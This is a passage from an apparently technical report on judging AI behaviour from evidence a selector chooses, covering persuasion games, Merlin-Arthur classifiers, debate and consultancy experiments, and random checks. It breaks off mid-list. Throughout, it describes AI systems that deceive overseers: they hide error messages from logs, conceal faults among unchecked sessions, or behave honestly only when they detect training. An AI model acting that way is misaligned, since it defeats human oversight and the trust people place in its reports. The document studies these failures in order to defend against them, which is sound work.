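Verification can be useful even when it is incomplete. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who must accept or reject a speaker's request. Whether the request deserves acceptance depends on two facts, which they call aspects. The speaker knows both and always wants acceptance, but the listener can check only one.

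In their first example, each aspect is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the listener should accept if the two add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker can check the first aspect and accept if it is at least 1/2, which gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. The listener does better by letting the speaker choose which aspect to check and accepting only if it is at least 2/3. This lowers the error rate to one in six, the lowest any rule can achieve. The choice helps because the speaker picks the higher number, and the higher threshold compensates for that selection. An overseer should likewise apply a stricter standard to evidence chosen by a selector than to evidence drawn at random.

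When the request depends on how the aspects relate, the listener sometimes has to check at random. Suppose a lawyer wants a suspect released because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one witness. Each testimony can take any of ten values, all combinations are equally likely, and release is right when the two differ. Under the best rule, the lawyer reports both testimonies and the judge tosses a coin to decide which one to check. If the testimonies agree, the lawyer has to misreport one of them, and the judge catches the lie half the time. The judge therefore errs in 5% of cases overall. If the lawyer's report alone determined which testimony the judge checked, the judge would err in at least 9% of cases.

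Some error is unavoidable. Suppose an employer wants a worker with good records in two previous jobs but can call only one former employer. One candidate was good in both jobs, and two others were each good in only one. If the employer accepts the first candidate after a call, one of the other two could have made the same claims and passed the same call. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, under any rule, the probabilities of error for these three candidates add up to at least 1. They also prove that with two jobs the best rule errs at most a third of the time, and that the employer has no reason to abandon the rule once the candidate has spoken.

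How a receiver should interpret a chosen fact also depends on who sets the rules. *Selected Facts* analyzes the arrangement that best suits a speaker who reveals one aspect. In that arrangement, the speaker does not always reveal the strongest fact, so the receiver has to allow for the possibility that the speaker's case is stronger than the revealed fact suggests.

### When the best of many is informative

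Chosen evidence is sometimes better than random evidence, although the five clean items chosen by an approval-seeking selector proved nothing. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees random observations with one who sees the highest observations from a larger batch. The second evaluator knows about the selection and adjusts for it. In the paper's simplest model, each observation equals an unknown quality plus noise.

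Whether selection helps the evaluator depends on the shape of the noise. With normal noise (the bell curve), it always helps. The best of 100 observations is higher than a typical one, but the evaluator can subtract the expected boost, and the remaining scatter is smaller. If a single observation has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.43. With exponential noise, where very high values are more common, that figure rises to 1.28, and selection always hurts. Selection makes no difference with Gumbel noise, a distribution between these two. As the batch grows without limit, the evaluator can determine the quality exactly from a single selected observation if the noise has a thin enough upper tail, as normal noise does.

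Examiners use this result when they let candidates answer four questions out of five, since a candidate's best answers can reveal a lot about ability. It also applies to a selector showing an agent's best work if the overseer wants to know how capable the agent is. It doesn't apply well to a search for rare faults, because the model assumes that a worse candidate does worse on every question, including their best ones. An agent that leaks customer records in one session out of 1,000 may do outstanding work in the other 999, so its best sessions can look the same as those of an agent that never leaks.

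### A helpful selector and a hostile one

One way to make selected evidence trustworthy is to train the judge against a selector that tries to mislead it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) does this with a classifier, Arthur, and two selectors, Merlin and Morgana. Arthur sees only a small piece of each case, such as a few pixels of an image. Merlin picks pieces to help Arthur find the right class, while Morgana picks pieces to make Arthur name the wrong one. Arthur is not told which selector sent the piece, and may answer "Don't know".

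This arrangement works against the codes described earlier, in which the position of one pixel revealed the digit. Suppose pictures of boats and islands both contain sea and sky, and Merlin shows sea for boats and sky for islands. Arthur would classify the pictures correctly from uninformative pieces. But Morgana can show the sky from a boat picture, and Arthur would call it an island. Once Arthur learns to answer "Don't know" to sea and sky, Merlin has to identify a boat by showing something that only a boat has.

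Two measurable conditions express how well this has worked. Let $c(x)$ be the true class of case $x$, either 1 or −1, let $M(x)$ and $\widehat{M}(x)$ be the pieces that Merlin and Morgana choose, and let $A$ be Arthur's answer. For each class,

$$\text{completeness:}\quad P\big[A(M(x)) = c(x)\big] \ge 1-\epsilon_c$$

$$\text{soundness:}\quad P\big[A(\widehat{M}(x)) = -c(x)\big] \le \epsilon_s$$

Completeness means that Merlin nearly always leads Arthur to the right class, and soundness means that Morgana rarely leads Arthur to the wrong one. Together they guarantee a minimum precision. The precision of a piece is the probability that another case containing the same piece belongs to the same class, so a precision of 1 means that the piece settles the matter by itself. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that Merlin's average precision is at least

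$$1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r}{1-\epsilon_c+r/B}, \qquad \text{where } r=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

- $r$ is the soundness error $\epsilon_s$, scaled up when Morgana is weak or $\kappa$ is high.
- $B$ is the class imbalance, which is 1 when both classes are equally common.
- $\alpha$ is Morgana's strength relative to Merlin, measured on cases that contain a piece Merlin could have used to convince Arthur. If Morgana is equally good at finding such pieces, $\alpha$ is 1.
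- $\kappa$, the asymmetric feature correlation, is large when a group of pieces is spread over many cases in one class but crowded into a few cases in the other.

With both error rates at 5% and the other quantities at 1, the guaranteed precision is 90%. If Morgana is a tenth as strong as Merlin, the guarantee drops to 61%. If $\kappa$ is also 10, it drops to 11%, which is worthless for two equally common classes, where guessing gives 50%.

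A small invented data set shows why $\kappa$ matters. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show a single fruit, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy works on 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only on the other two. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so it indicates the first class with a precision of only 50%.

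Wäldchen and colleagues can't currently confirm that a given data set has a low $\kappa$. They prove that $\kappa$ is at most the number of different pieces a selector could show from one case, but for an engineer who sees 17 sessions out of 10,000, that bound is about 10<sup>53</sup>. They conjecture that even a high $\kappa$ would be computationally hard for Merlin to exploit. In tests on handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the guaranteed minimum, though far above it when the pieces were very small.

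They also tried to make Merlin conceal a bias. They trained the system on census records to accept only men, let Merlin show one attribute of each person, and penalised Merlin for showing sex. Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which attribute was shown. When they required soundness of at least 90%, the same penalty no longer hid the bias, and Merlin went back to showing sex. A heavier penalty stopped that, but accuracy fell to 45%, about chance, so the system no longer discriminated. This worked only after they removed marital status and relationship from the records, because both correlate strongly with sex and Merlin could show them instead.

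A hostile selector with a faulty agent could always show five clean items, so a sound Arthur has to answer "Don't know" whenever it sees them. But five clean items are all that a helpful selector could show from a faultless agent. Completeness therefore fails for faultless agents, and so does the method's guarantee. A faulty item proves that a fault exists, because no selector can find one in a faultless agent's work, but a small selection of clean items can't rule out even a common fault.

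### Rewarding approval and explanation together

A system can also learn to mislead because of how it is rewarded. Christiano considered training an agent to choose both an action and an explanation of it. The reward would be the overseer's approval of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, explains how the agent can then learn to mislead the overseer when a good explanation would lower approval.

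Suppose a copied essay earns 10 points of approval if the overseer doesn't know it is copied and 2 if the overseer does, and explaining the copying earns 3 points for informativeness. The agent gets 10 by keeping quiet and 5 by explaining, so it keeps quiet. A larger bonus can make the agent prefer misconduct that gives it something informative to confess. If explaining the copying earns 9, the agent gets 11 for copying and confessing, but only 9 for an original essay that earns 8 for approval and, because there is little to explain, 1 for informativeness. Under either bonus, the agent will also pass over an honest, useful action whose explanation the overseer would dislike if a blander action scores higher.

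Saunders proposes that the overseer rate each action before seeing its explanation, but after seeing every earlier explanation, and reward an explanation only for what it adds. The first copied essay then earns 10 for approval and 9 for its explanation. The second earns 2 for approval and nothing for its explanation, because the overseer has learned to recognise copying. Since training treats each action as a separate episode, the agent gains nothing by saving its explanation for later.

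This works only if each explanation helps the overseer recognise a whole class of similar actions. Saunders lists other difficulties. Training becomes harder because each type of explanation earns its reward only once. The agent may also be able to carry out a deception before it can explain it well enough, and nobody could detect the problem in the meantime. Some deceptions may have no explanation that generalises.

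The scheme also rewards the first instance of each kind of misconduct, which is tolerable when the misconduct is in an essay but unacceptable when it is a leak of bank records. A separate selector avoids this problem because it explains what the target has already done. Its designer can also exclude approval of the target from its reward. But approval of the selector's own report may still affect the reward if users give higher ratings to evenings when the selector reports no problems.

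### Training on what the overseer can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, an ordinary training method, can produce misleading behaviour whenever the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened. The method trains a system towards the behaviour people prefer when they compare examples.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and the user reads the log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, and that an untouched machine is worth 0. A user who sees an empty log, and thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden an error or left the machine untouched, values the result at −3. This is higher than the −5 for a visible failure, so training favours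 hiding errors. Training would favour leaving them visible only if the user were more than 5/6 sure that an empty log meant a hidden error.

Lang and colleagues compare two measures of a system's behaviour. $J$ is its true average value to the person, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the average value that the person would estimate from what they can see. Training pushes up $J_{\text{obs}}$. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the person overestimates the result and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. The two measures then differ by exactly these errors:

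$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

A system that looks best but isn't has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than one that is best but doesn't look it, so the left-hand side is larger for the first system. The right-hand side must be larger too, which requires a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$ or both. Lang and colleagues call a higher $E^+$ deceptive inflation, since the system looks better by making the person overestimate it. They call a lower $E^-$ overjustification, since the system gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view.

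A selector trained on the engineer's ratings could go wrong in both ways. It could leave out bad sessions, because the rating can't reflect a session the engineer never saw. If the engineer is very suspicious, it could fill the 17 places with elaborate reassurance. A selector is in some respects a harder case than the one in the theorem, because its whole function is to influence what the person sees. Lang and colleagues set aside systems that do this directly, and assume that what the person sees depends only on the state of the environment.

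They also tested a partial fix, in which the training process takes account of what the overseer could see and would have believed. Simulated overseers gave the feedback in four small test cases. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of them, and the adjusted training found it in three. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine what the overseer valued. A designer would also need to know how the overseer draws conclusions from a partial view, which differs from person to person. If the feedback does contain enough information, small errors in the designer's model of this reasoning cause only small errors in the inferred values.

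### Error, persuasion and dishonesty

The system in the installation example can deceive its overseer without planning to. Lang and colleagues distinguish this from deceptive alignment, where the system has a hidden aim. Honest error is a third case, where no reward or aim favours the omission. An engineer who finds a missed fault should find out which of these caused it, because the same repair won't work for all three.

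| Cause of the omission | Where missed faults are likely to lie | What is likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | among faults that are hard to recognise | better training, or a second selector with different weaknesses |
| Training that rewards persuasion | among faults that would lower the overseer's rating | ratings that wait for a fuller check |
| Deliberate dishonesty | wherever the selector expects no check | checks that the selector can't predict |

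Planted faults could help to distinguish a selector that makes honest mistakes from one that avoids reporting serious faults. Suppose an engineer inserts faults that are equally easy to detect, half of them trivial and half serious enough to stop a release. If the selector misses 10% of both kinds, it is probably making mistakes. If it misses 10% of the trivial faults and 40% of the serious ones, it probably either learned to avoid reporting serious faults or is hiding them on purpose. Telling learned avoidance from deliberate hiding is harder, because a deliberately dishonest selector might realise which faults were planted and report them all.

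### An opposed selector

The most direct way to counter a selector whose goal is approval is to add a second one whose goal is rejection. For the agent with 20 faulty items, the second selector would show the overseer five faulty ones. If it shows five clean items instead, it probably couldn't find anything worse. How reassuring that is depends on how good the selector is at finding faults.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between the parties brings out all the relevant evidence. A well-informed decision-maker who understands the parties' motives may not need competition, for the same reason Grossman's apple buyer doesn't. For one who lacks that knowledge, competition is generally not enough, though strongly opposed interests help. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's restatement, the condition for full disclosure is that someone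 wants the truth known, whatever it is. An approval-seeker and a rejection-seeker meet this condition when one verdict is right and either of them can prove it. They may not meet it when the truth suits neither of them, for instance if an agent is safe but a much cheaper one would do the same job.

A selector whose goal is rejection also has an incentive to mislead. It can show an edited test file without the instruction that asked for the edit. The other selector can respond by showing the instruction, but each such exchange uses two of the engineer's 17 places. The approach also depends on the opponent's ability to show what is wrong. An opponent may detect that a long argument fails without being able to locate the faulty step, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Experiments on debate test whether judges do better despite this problem.

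### Several selectors

An overseer could instead give several selectors the same task and combine what they find. If each has a 10% chance of missing a fault and their misses are independent, all three of a group of three would miss it in 1 of 1,000 cases.

Selectors built from the same model or similar training data are unlikely to miss faults independently. Suppose each selector misses 10% of faults, half of which no selector can recognise, and that their other misses are independent. Three selectors would then all miss about 5% of faults, 50 times the 0.1% expected if all their misses were independent. A hundred selectors would still miss 5%. Their agreement would look like strong evidence, even though most of it came from their shared training. Dishonest selectors could be worse, since copies of one model with a common aim might leave out the same items without communicating.

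Consulting more experts can even make the overseer worse off. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* models a person who pays to consult experts one at a time, without knowing which are unbiased and which always want a higher action. A biased expert has a reason to imitate an unbiased one, so that the person stops asking. The more consultation the person is likely to do, the less informative each expert becomes. More available experts, more trustworthy experts or cheaper consultations can therefore each leave the person worse off. The experts in this model only make statements. Selectors that have to show real records have less room for imitation, although the five clean items show that they still have some.

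### Paying for confirmed finds

Another remedy is to reward the selector for each fault the overseer confirms, and never for approval. Showing five clean items then earns the selector nothing, and hiding a fault forfeits a reward. The selector also has to do the searching. Di Tillio and colleagues analyse a related arrangement, in which a biased researcher pays to collect data and the evaluator agrees to look at only one observation. If collecting data is cheap enough and the noise has a thin enough upper tail, the evaluator does better this way than with any random sample they would have to pay to examine. The researcher in that model still wants to persuade, so the result supports shifting the cost of search to the selector more than it supports rewarding the selector for faults.

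The reward has to discourage false alarms, because each one takes seven minutes of the engineer's time. Suppose a confirmed find earns 1 point and a rejected one loses a quarter of a point. Submitting a record then raises the expected score whenever the record has more than a 20% chance of being confirmed. That threshold is sensible for slow code but far too strict for a leak, which the bank in the earlier example had good reason to check for at a probability of 2%. Rewards and penalties would therefore have to vary with the stakes, which again raises the question of whose estimate of the stakes to use.

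Rewarding the selector for each find also encourages repetition, since 15 records of one rewritten test would earn 15 points. Saunders's rule of rewarding only new information would correct this. The selector's neglect of faults that the overseer can't recognise would be harder to correct. The selector loses a quarter of a point when the engineer looks at a real fault and rejects it, so it learns to look for faults the engineer already understands.

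### Random checks

Random checks don't depend on the selector's motives at all. The overseer draws some of the passed-over items by chance and inspects them. If a share $p$ of those items is faulty, the chance that $n$ checks find none is $(1-p)^n$. To find at least one with 95% probability, the overseer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If one passed-over item in 1,000 is faulty, this comes to about 3,000 checks, which would take 350 hours at seven minutes each, or 600 nights at five a night. The number of checks doubles if the overseer recognises only half of the faults they look at. The calculation assumes a large pool, but how large doesn't affect the result.

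Catching a selector's honest mistakes can take fewer checks than catching deliberate concealment. A selector that ranks items sensibly but imperfectly will probably leave most missed faults just below the cut-off. If one in 100 of the items there is faulty, about 300 checks should be enough to find one. But a dishonest selector could put the faults it wants to hide at the very bottom of the ranking, where these checks wouldn't reach. An overseer who distrusts the selector therefore has to sample the whole pool, which takes more checks.

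Combining the selector's choices with random checks seems best, because even a few random checks limit what a dishonest selector can hide. Checking five randomly chosen passed-over sessions a night for a year would give a 95% chance of revealing any fault that occurs in more than about one in 600 of them, provided the engineer recognises it. Random checks also provide the feedback that receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues needed to become sceptical.

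The prospect of a check can change a selector's behaviour before anyone finds anything. The judge in Glazer and Rubinstein's example had a 50% chance of exposing a lie, because the lawyer had to misreport one of only two testimonies. If a selector hides 30 bad sessions among 10,000, five random checks have only a 1.5% chance of exposing it. To deter it, the penalty would have to be about 67 times what it gains by hiding them. A designer can set penalties that large in training, or check far more items there than in daily use, but a selector that can tell training from use could behave honestly only in training.

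Easy checking doesn't always make the sender more open, either. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) describes an earlier result by Matysková and Montes, in which a sender facing a single receiver may reveal more so that the receiver won't bother to investigate. The paper's own model has a large audience whose members decide separately whether to check, and the usual deterrence argument does not hold there. A lone engineer resembles the single receiver, while a developer publishing selected safety evidence for customers, regulators and journalists faces something closer to the large audience.

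## Experiments in which a weak classifier sees only what a selector reveals

A selector can help or mislead a judge, and theory alone doesn't determine how large either effect will be for a particular judge. Experiments with pictures can measure both. The judge, which stands in for the overseer, is a small neural network that classifies each picture from the few pixels it receives. The experimenters know what each picture shows, so they can check every verdict. They can also set exactly how many pixels the judge sees, for instance four, and control how strong the selector is.

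### Debate and consultancy

These experiments compare two protocols, or sets of rules for choosing what the judge sees. In consultancy, one selector proposes an answer and chooses the evidence for it. In debate, two selectors with opposed goals take turns choosing the evidence.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system won. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which the judge prefers. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.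 The judge decides from this one line of argument, without seeing a full comparison of the two places.

Consultancy came later, as a baseline for debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the version Michael and colleagues used in 2023, in which the consultant argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. If the judge always believes the consultant, the judge is right half the time, however good the evidence, so part of debate's advantage over this baseline may come from forcing the consultant to lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore recommends open consultancy as a cleaner baseline, since it also has no critic but doesn't force the consultant to argue for a falsehood.

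### Which questions a debate can settle

Irving and colleagues support debate with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They imagine a judge that can make only quick checks and debaters with unlimited computing power. A lone debater can convince this judge of any answer that has quickly checkable evidence, and the problems with such answers make up the class NP. For example, a single session can prove that an agent rewrote a test at least once, but no small set of sessions can prove that it never did. The judge can settle the second claim with the help of an opponent who has read every session. The opponent will show the judge a session in which the agent rewrote a test if there is one, so if it shows none, the judge can conclude that none exists.

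With more turns, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an extremely long time. PSPACE contains all of NP and is probably far larger. One problem in PSPACE is counting the primes below a billion. Suppose a debater gives a false total. It must also state how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes its count for the upper half. At least one of those counts must be false, and the opponent points to it. The debater then has to split that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

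*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the disputed answer comes from a computation with about a million elementary steps. One debater writes out the result of every step, and the opponent names a step that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step to check and 3 bits to check it. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit to what the judge reads.

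If human oversight worked like this, the inspection budget would hardly matter, but the result assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and an opponent who can always find the false step. The obfuscated arguments problem would make the second assumption false. Irving and colleagues call their complexity argument only an analogy, and they tested debate on a much simpler task.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

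Their test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to name the digit from a few randomly chosen pixels that contain ink, and then kept the judge fixed. Two selectors could see the whole picture. One defended the true digit, and the other had to commit to a false digit before the game began. The selectors took turns revealing ink pixels, which they could choose freely but not falsify, and the digit the judge scored higher won. Both selectors were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge to score them.

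The judge named 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debates, the honest selector won on 88.9% of pictures with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

The baseline figures measure the judge's accuracy in choosing among ten digits, whereas the debate figures measure how often the honest selector won when the judge compared only two. The debate test was still demanding, because the honest selector had to beat all nine possible lies, each in a separate game. But it could choose different pixels against each lie, whereas random selection can't adapt to the lie.

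Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not commit to a digit in advance and won if the judge named any wrong digit, which is the same standard as the baseline. The honest selector won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The gain over the baseline was 15 points with six pixels, about half of the headline gain, and 11.5 points with four, less than a third of it. The rest of the headline gain came from making the liar name its lie in advance. The equivalent for an overseer would be to make each selector state its conclusion before it shows the first record.

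Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest this was because the selectors could reveal only ink. The best proof that a 5 is not an 8 is the blank space where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest selector could not show that space. A selector that can show only what an agent did has the same trouble proving that the agent skipped a step.

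### Four cells out of 36

The 2018 experiment had no lone selector, so it couldn't show how much of the gain was due to the opponent. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds a lone selector for comparison. It divides each picture into 36 cells and shows the judge four, which allows 58,905 selections. The pictures are handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs. Each collection also has an altered version in which the average picture and the correlations between pixels are the same for every class, so a judge can't use them to tell the classes apart.

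Good selection can greatly improve a judge's accuracy. A judge trained on random cells classifies 60.6% of the digits correctly when it sees four random cells. When a selector instead chooses the cells that best support the answer of a classifier that sees the whole picture, the judge reaches 99.2%, the same accuracy as that classifier.

The 99.2% doesn't show that four cells contain enough information to identify a digit, though. On the colour photographs, the full-picture classifier is right only 70.9% of the time, and the judge is right 70.2% of the time when it sees the cells that best support that classifier's answers. This suggests that the judge gave the same answer as the classifier in most of the cases where the classifier was wrong. If a selector can lead a judge so easily to a true answer, it can probably also lead it to a false one.

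The experiment distinguishes answer accuracy (how often the selector's proposed answer is right) from judge accuracy (how often the judge's own verdict is right). Answer accuracy matters most when developers use the judge's scores to train a system and then rely on its answers. An engineer who reads 17 sessions and decides personally should care more about judge accuracy.

To vary the selector's strength, the experimenters used quantilization, a method that Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the options and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Here the options are the 58,905 selections, ranked by how confident they make the judge in an answer. With $q = 0.01$, the selector picks at random from the top 589. With $q = 1$, it picks at random from all of them and has no strength. At full strength, it is a maximizer, which always takes the top-ranked selection.

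Limiting strength in this way limits the harm, because no option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under random choice. If a disastrous option has a 1 in 10,000 chance under random choice, its chance with $q = 0.01$ is at most 1 in 100.

The lone selector proposes the answer with the highest average score across its top selections, and then shows the judge one of those selections. At zero strength, it therefore averages the judge's opinion over all 58,905. At full strength, only the best selection counts. In debate, the opponent tries to lower the judge's confidence in the proposed answer, and both selectors search with limited or full strength. These are the results against a fixed judge, in per cent, with the selectors in debate revealing one cell at a time:

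| Pictures | Judge, random cells | Judge, best possible cells | Answer, zero strength | Answer, lone selector at full strength | Answer, debate at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6 | 99.2 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Digits, altered | 58.0 | 99.7 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Clothing | 66.7 | 90.5 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Clothing, altered | 55.6 | 96.8 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Photographs | 39.3 | 70.2 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
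| Photographs, altered | 31.0 | 67.4 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

The lone selector's answers got worse as it grew stronger, by between 3.1 and 22.8 points. Suppose the picture is a 4. The weakest selector proposes 4 because the judge favours 4 on average over all selections. But if the best group of cells for a 4 makes the judge 99.5% confident, and one odd group makes it 99.9% confident in a 9, the strongest selector finds the odd group and proposes 9. The judge was trained on random cells, which almost never form such a group, so training did little to correct its overconfidence.

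On the altered clothing pictures, the judge would have done better with four random cells (55.6%) than with the four that the strongest lone selector chose (50.6%). When a selector searched the same 58,905 selections for cells that supported the full-picture classifier's answer, the judge reached 96.8%. Both searches were equally thorough, so the 46-point difference came entirely from what each selector was searching for.

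Debate prevented most of this damage, because the opponent controls half the cells and can spoil an odd group, which makes it harder for the selector to exploit the judge. At full strength, debate's answers were between 4.0 points less accurate and 1.8 points more accurate than at zero strength. But debate improved accuracy little, and even at the best strength the gain over zero strength was never more than 2.9 points.

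The zero-strength answer is harder to beat than it sounds, however, because it requires the judge's opinion on every possible selection. Those opinions are easy to get from a small network but impossible to get from a person, so a selector working for a human overseer would need an accurate simulation of that person.

Judge accuracy, by contrast, rose and then fell in five of the six collections as a lone selector grew stronger. On the altered digits, it rose from 58.0% with random cells to 79.5%, then fell to 72.0% at full strength. With each protocol at its best strength, judge accuracy was higher with consultancy in four collections and higher with debate in the other two, by at most 1.2 points. At full strength, accuracy was higher with debate in five collections, by 1.8 to 13.7 points, so debate is the safer choice for an overseer who can't control how hard a selector searches.

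A stronger opponent made the proposed answer slightly more likely to be right in nearly every case, but it made the judge's verdict worse, because the opponent chose its cells to undermine confidence in an answer that was usually correct.

### A judge trained on selected evidence

The use of a fixed judge in these experiments is disputed. Irving and colleagues fixed theirs because training it alongside the selectors requires knowing the right answers, which real overseers often don't. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* raises the concern that debate may win merely because it compensates for weaknesses in the judge that training could remove, whereas the theory behind debate assumes a judge limited only by computing power.

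The experimenters therefore also trained judges on the evidence that selectors chose. After each selection, they updated the judge using the true class, and the selectors then searched for weaknesses in the updated judge. When the judge could also see the proposed answer, it was about equally accurate with consultancy and with two-turn debate, in which each selector reveals two cells at once. On the digits, its accuracy was 94.4% with consultancy and 93.3% to 94.1% with two-turn debate, depending on the scoring rule. On the altered clothing, it was 75.5% with consultancy and 75.3% to 76.1% with two-turn debate. Four-turn debate did worse, at 88% to 89% on the digits and 65% to 68% on the altered clothing, and the experimenters found no clear explanation.

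The trained judges had learned to accept the proposed answer almost every time. This worked because they still penalized lies that the cells exposed, so proposing the truth was usually the best strategy. A human overseer could practise similarly on old cases with known faults, but the practice would have to include selections from a strong selector. The experiment is limited in this respect because its lone selectors searched only 1,296 selections during training, about 2% of the total. A more thorough search might still have found ways to fool the trained judges.

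In another set of runs, the judge could not see the proposed answer, and it reached 95.8% accuracy on the digits with a single selector. Some of that accuracy may come from a code like L2X's, since the judge and the selector adapted to each other. In a separate test, the selectors could send one extra bit with each cell. They used these bits mostly to repeat the proposed answer, which the judge in that test already knew, and accuracy barely changed.

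Judges that couldn't see the proposed answer did benefit from knowing which selector had revealed each cell. When the opponent acted only as a critic, this information raised judge accuracy on the digits from 87.0% to 92.3% in two-turn debates and from 73.7% to 85.2% in four-turn debates. An overseer who receives records from two selectors should therefore know which selector picked each one.

One scoring rule required the opponent to name an answer after hearing the first selector's, and allowed it to name the same one. When the first answer was strong, the opponent's best move was to agree, and then neither selector gained anything by revealing useful cells. In two-turn debates on the digits, the judge was right only 58.4% of the time, slightly worse than with random cells. The proposed answers were right 93.8% of the time, so measuring only their accuracy would have hidden the failure.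 Making the opponent wait until all four cells were visible before naming its answer raised judge accuracy to 87.8%.

### Where random evidence fails

Averaging over random cells worked well because almost any four cells of a picture give some clue to what it shows. The experimenters point out that this isn't true of many other tasks, since a few random lines from a book are rarely enough to answer a question about it.

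The engineer's sessions are more like the book than the pictures. Seventeen random sessions will usually include none of the 30 in which the agent rewrote a test. A zero-strength selector, which did well on pictures, would therefore approve a faulty agent as well as a faultless one, even after averaging over many random sets of 17. Debate might have a larger advantage here, because one bad session is decisive and an opponent has a strong incentive to find it, but the picture experiments can't confirm this.

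These experiments also can't measure how a human overseer would respond. The selector could test every selection on the judge before choosing one. Nobody can do that with a person, so odd selections that fool one particular person should be harder to find. But many people share the same biases, and a selector trained on thousands of users' ratings could learn to exploit them. Unlike the fixed judge, a person can know from the start that a selector chose the evidence.

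### Language models as judges

Later experiments used text instead of pictures. In a common design, the debaters can read a passage and quote from it, but the judge can't see it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate can beat consultancy in this setting because it gives the judge evidence from the passage. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed with consultants more often and became less accurate as the consultants became stronger. The picture experiments with a lone selector had a similar result.

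In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) hid pictures from a judge that could read only text. Two models that could see a picture described it and argued over a question about it. They debated only when they disagreed, and each defended the answer it believed. The weakest model alone was right on 30.7% of its disputed questions. Consultancy, in which a model advises the judge without an opponent, raised this to 46.5%, and debate raised it to 59.3%. For the strongest model, the figures were 55.0%, 59.9% and 60.5%. Adding an opponent therefore improved accuracy by 12.8 percentage points for the weakest model but only 0.6 for the strongest. The judge was also a larger model than the debaters, so its only weakness was that it couldn't see the picture. It had to rely on the debaters' descriptions, which, unlike revealed pixels, can be wrong.

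Debate has a less consistent record when the debaters have no hidden evidence to reveal. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about science and technology before various AI judges. Most of the judges gained little or nothing. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

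The judge's ability may explain some of this variation. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested code, logic and mathematics problems and found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain capability level. In one successful pairing, Opus 4.6 debated before Opus 4.5, a judge only slightly weaker than the debaters. The small networks in the picture experiments may have been well below that level, in which case a more capable judge could have made better use of the opponent's cells.

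## Experiments in which people judge an AI from what a selector shows them

Experiments with people are smaller and less precise than those with classifiers. Most experiments with people use video games, because researchers can measure how well each agent plays and participants can learn the rules in a few minutes.

### Choosing clips of a game-playing agent

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) describes a selector that makes a short video of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while chased by ghosts. Eating a power pill lets the player briefly eat the ghosts for extra points.

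The inspection budget is $k$ clips. The selector runs the agent through 50 games and calculates the importance of every situation $s$:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own estimate of the total reward it will collect if it makes move $a$ now and then plays as usual. Importance is therefore the gap between the best and worst moves available. The selector builds the video as it goes:

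1. While it has fewer than $k$ clips, it keeps the current situation.
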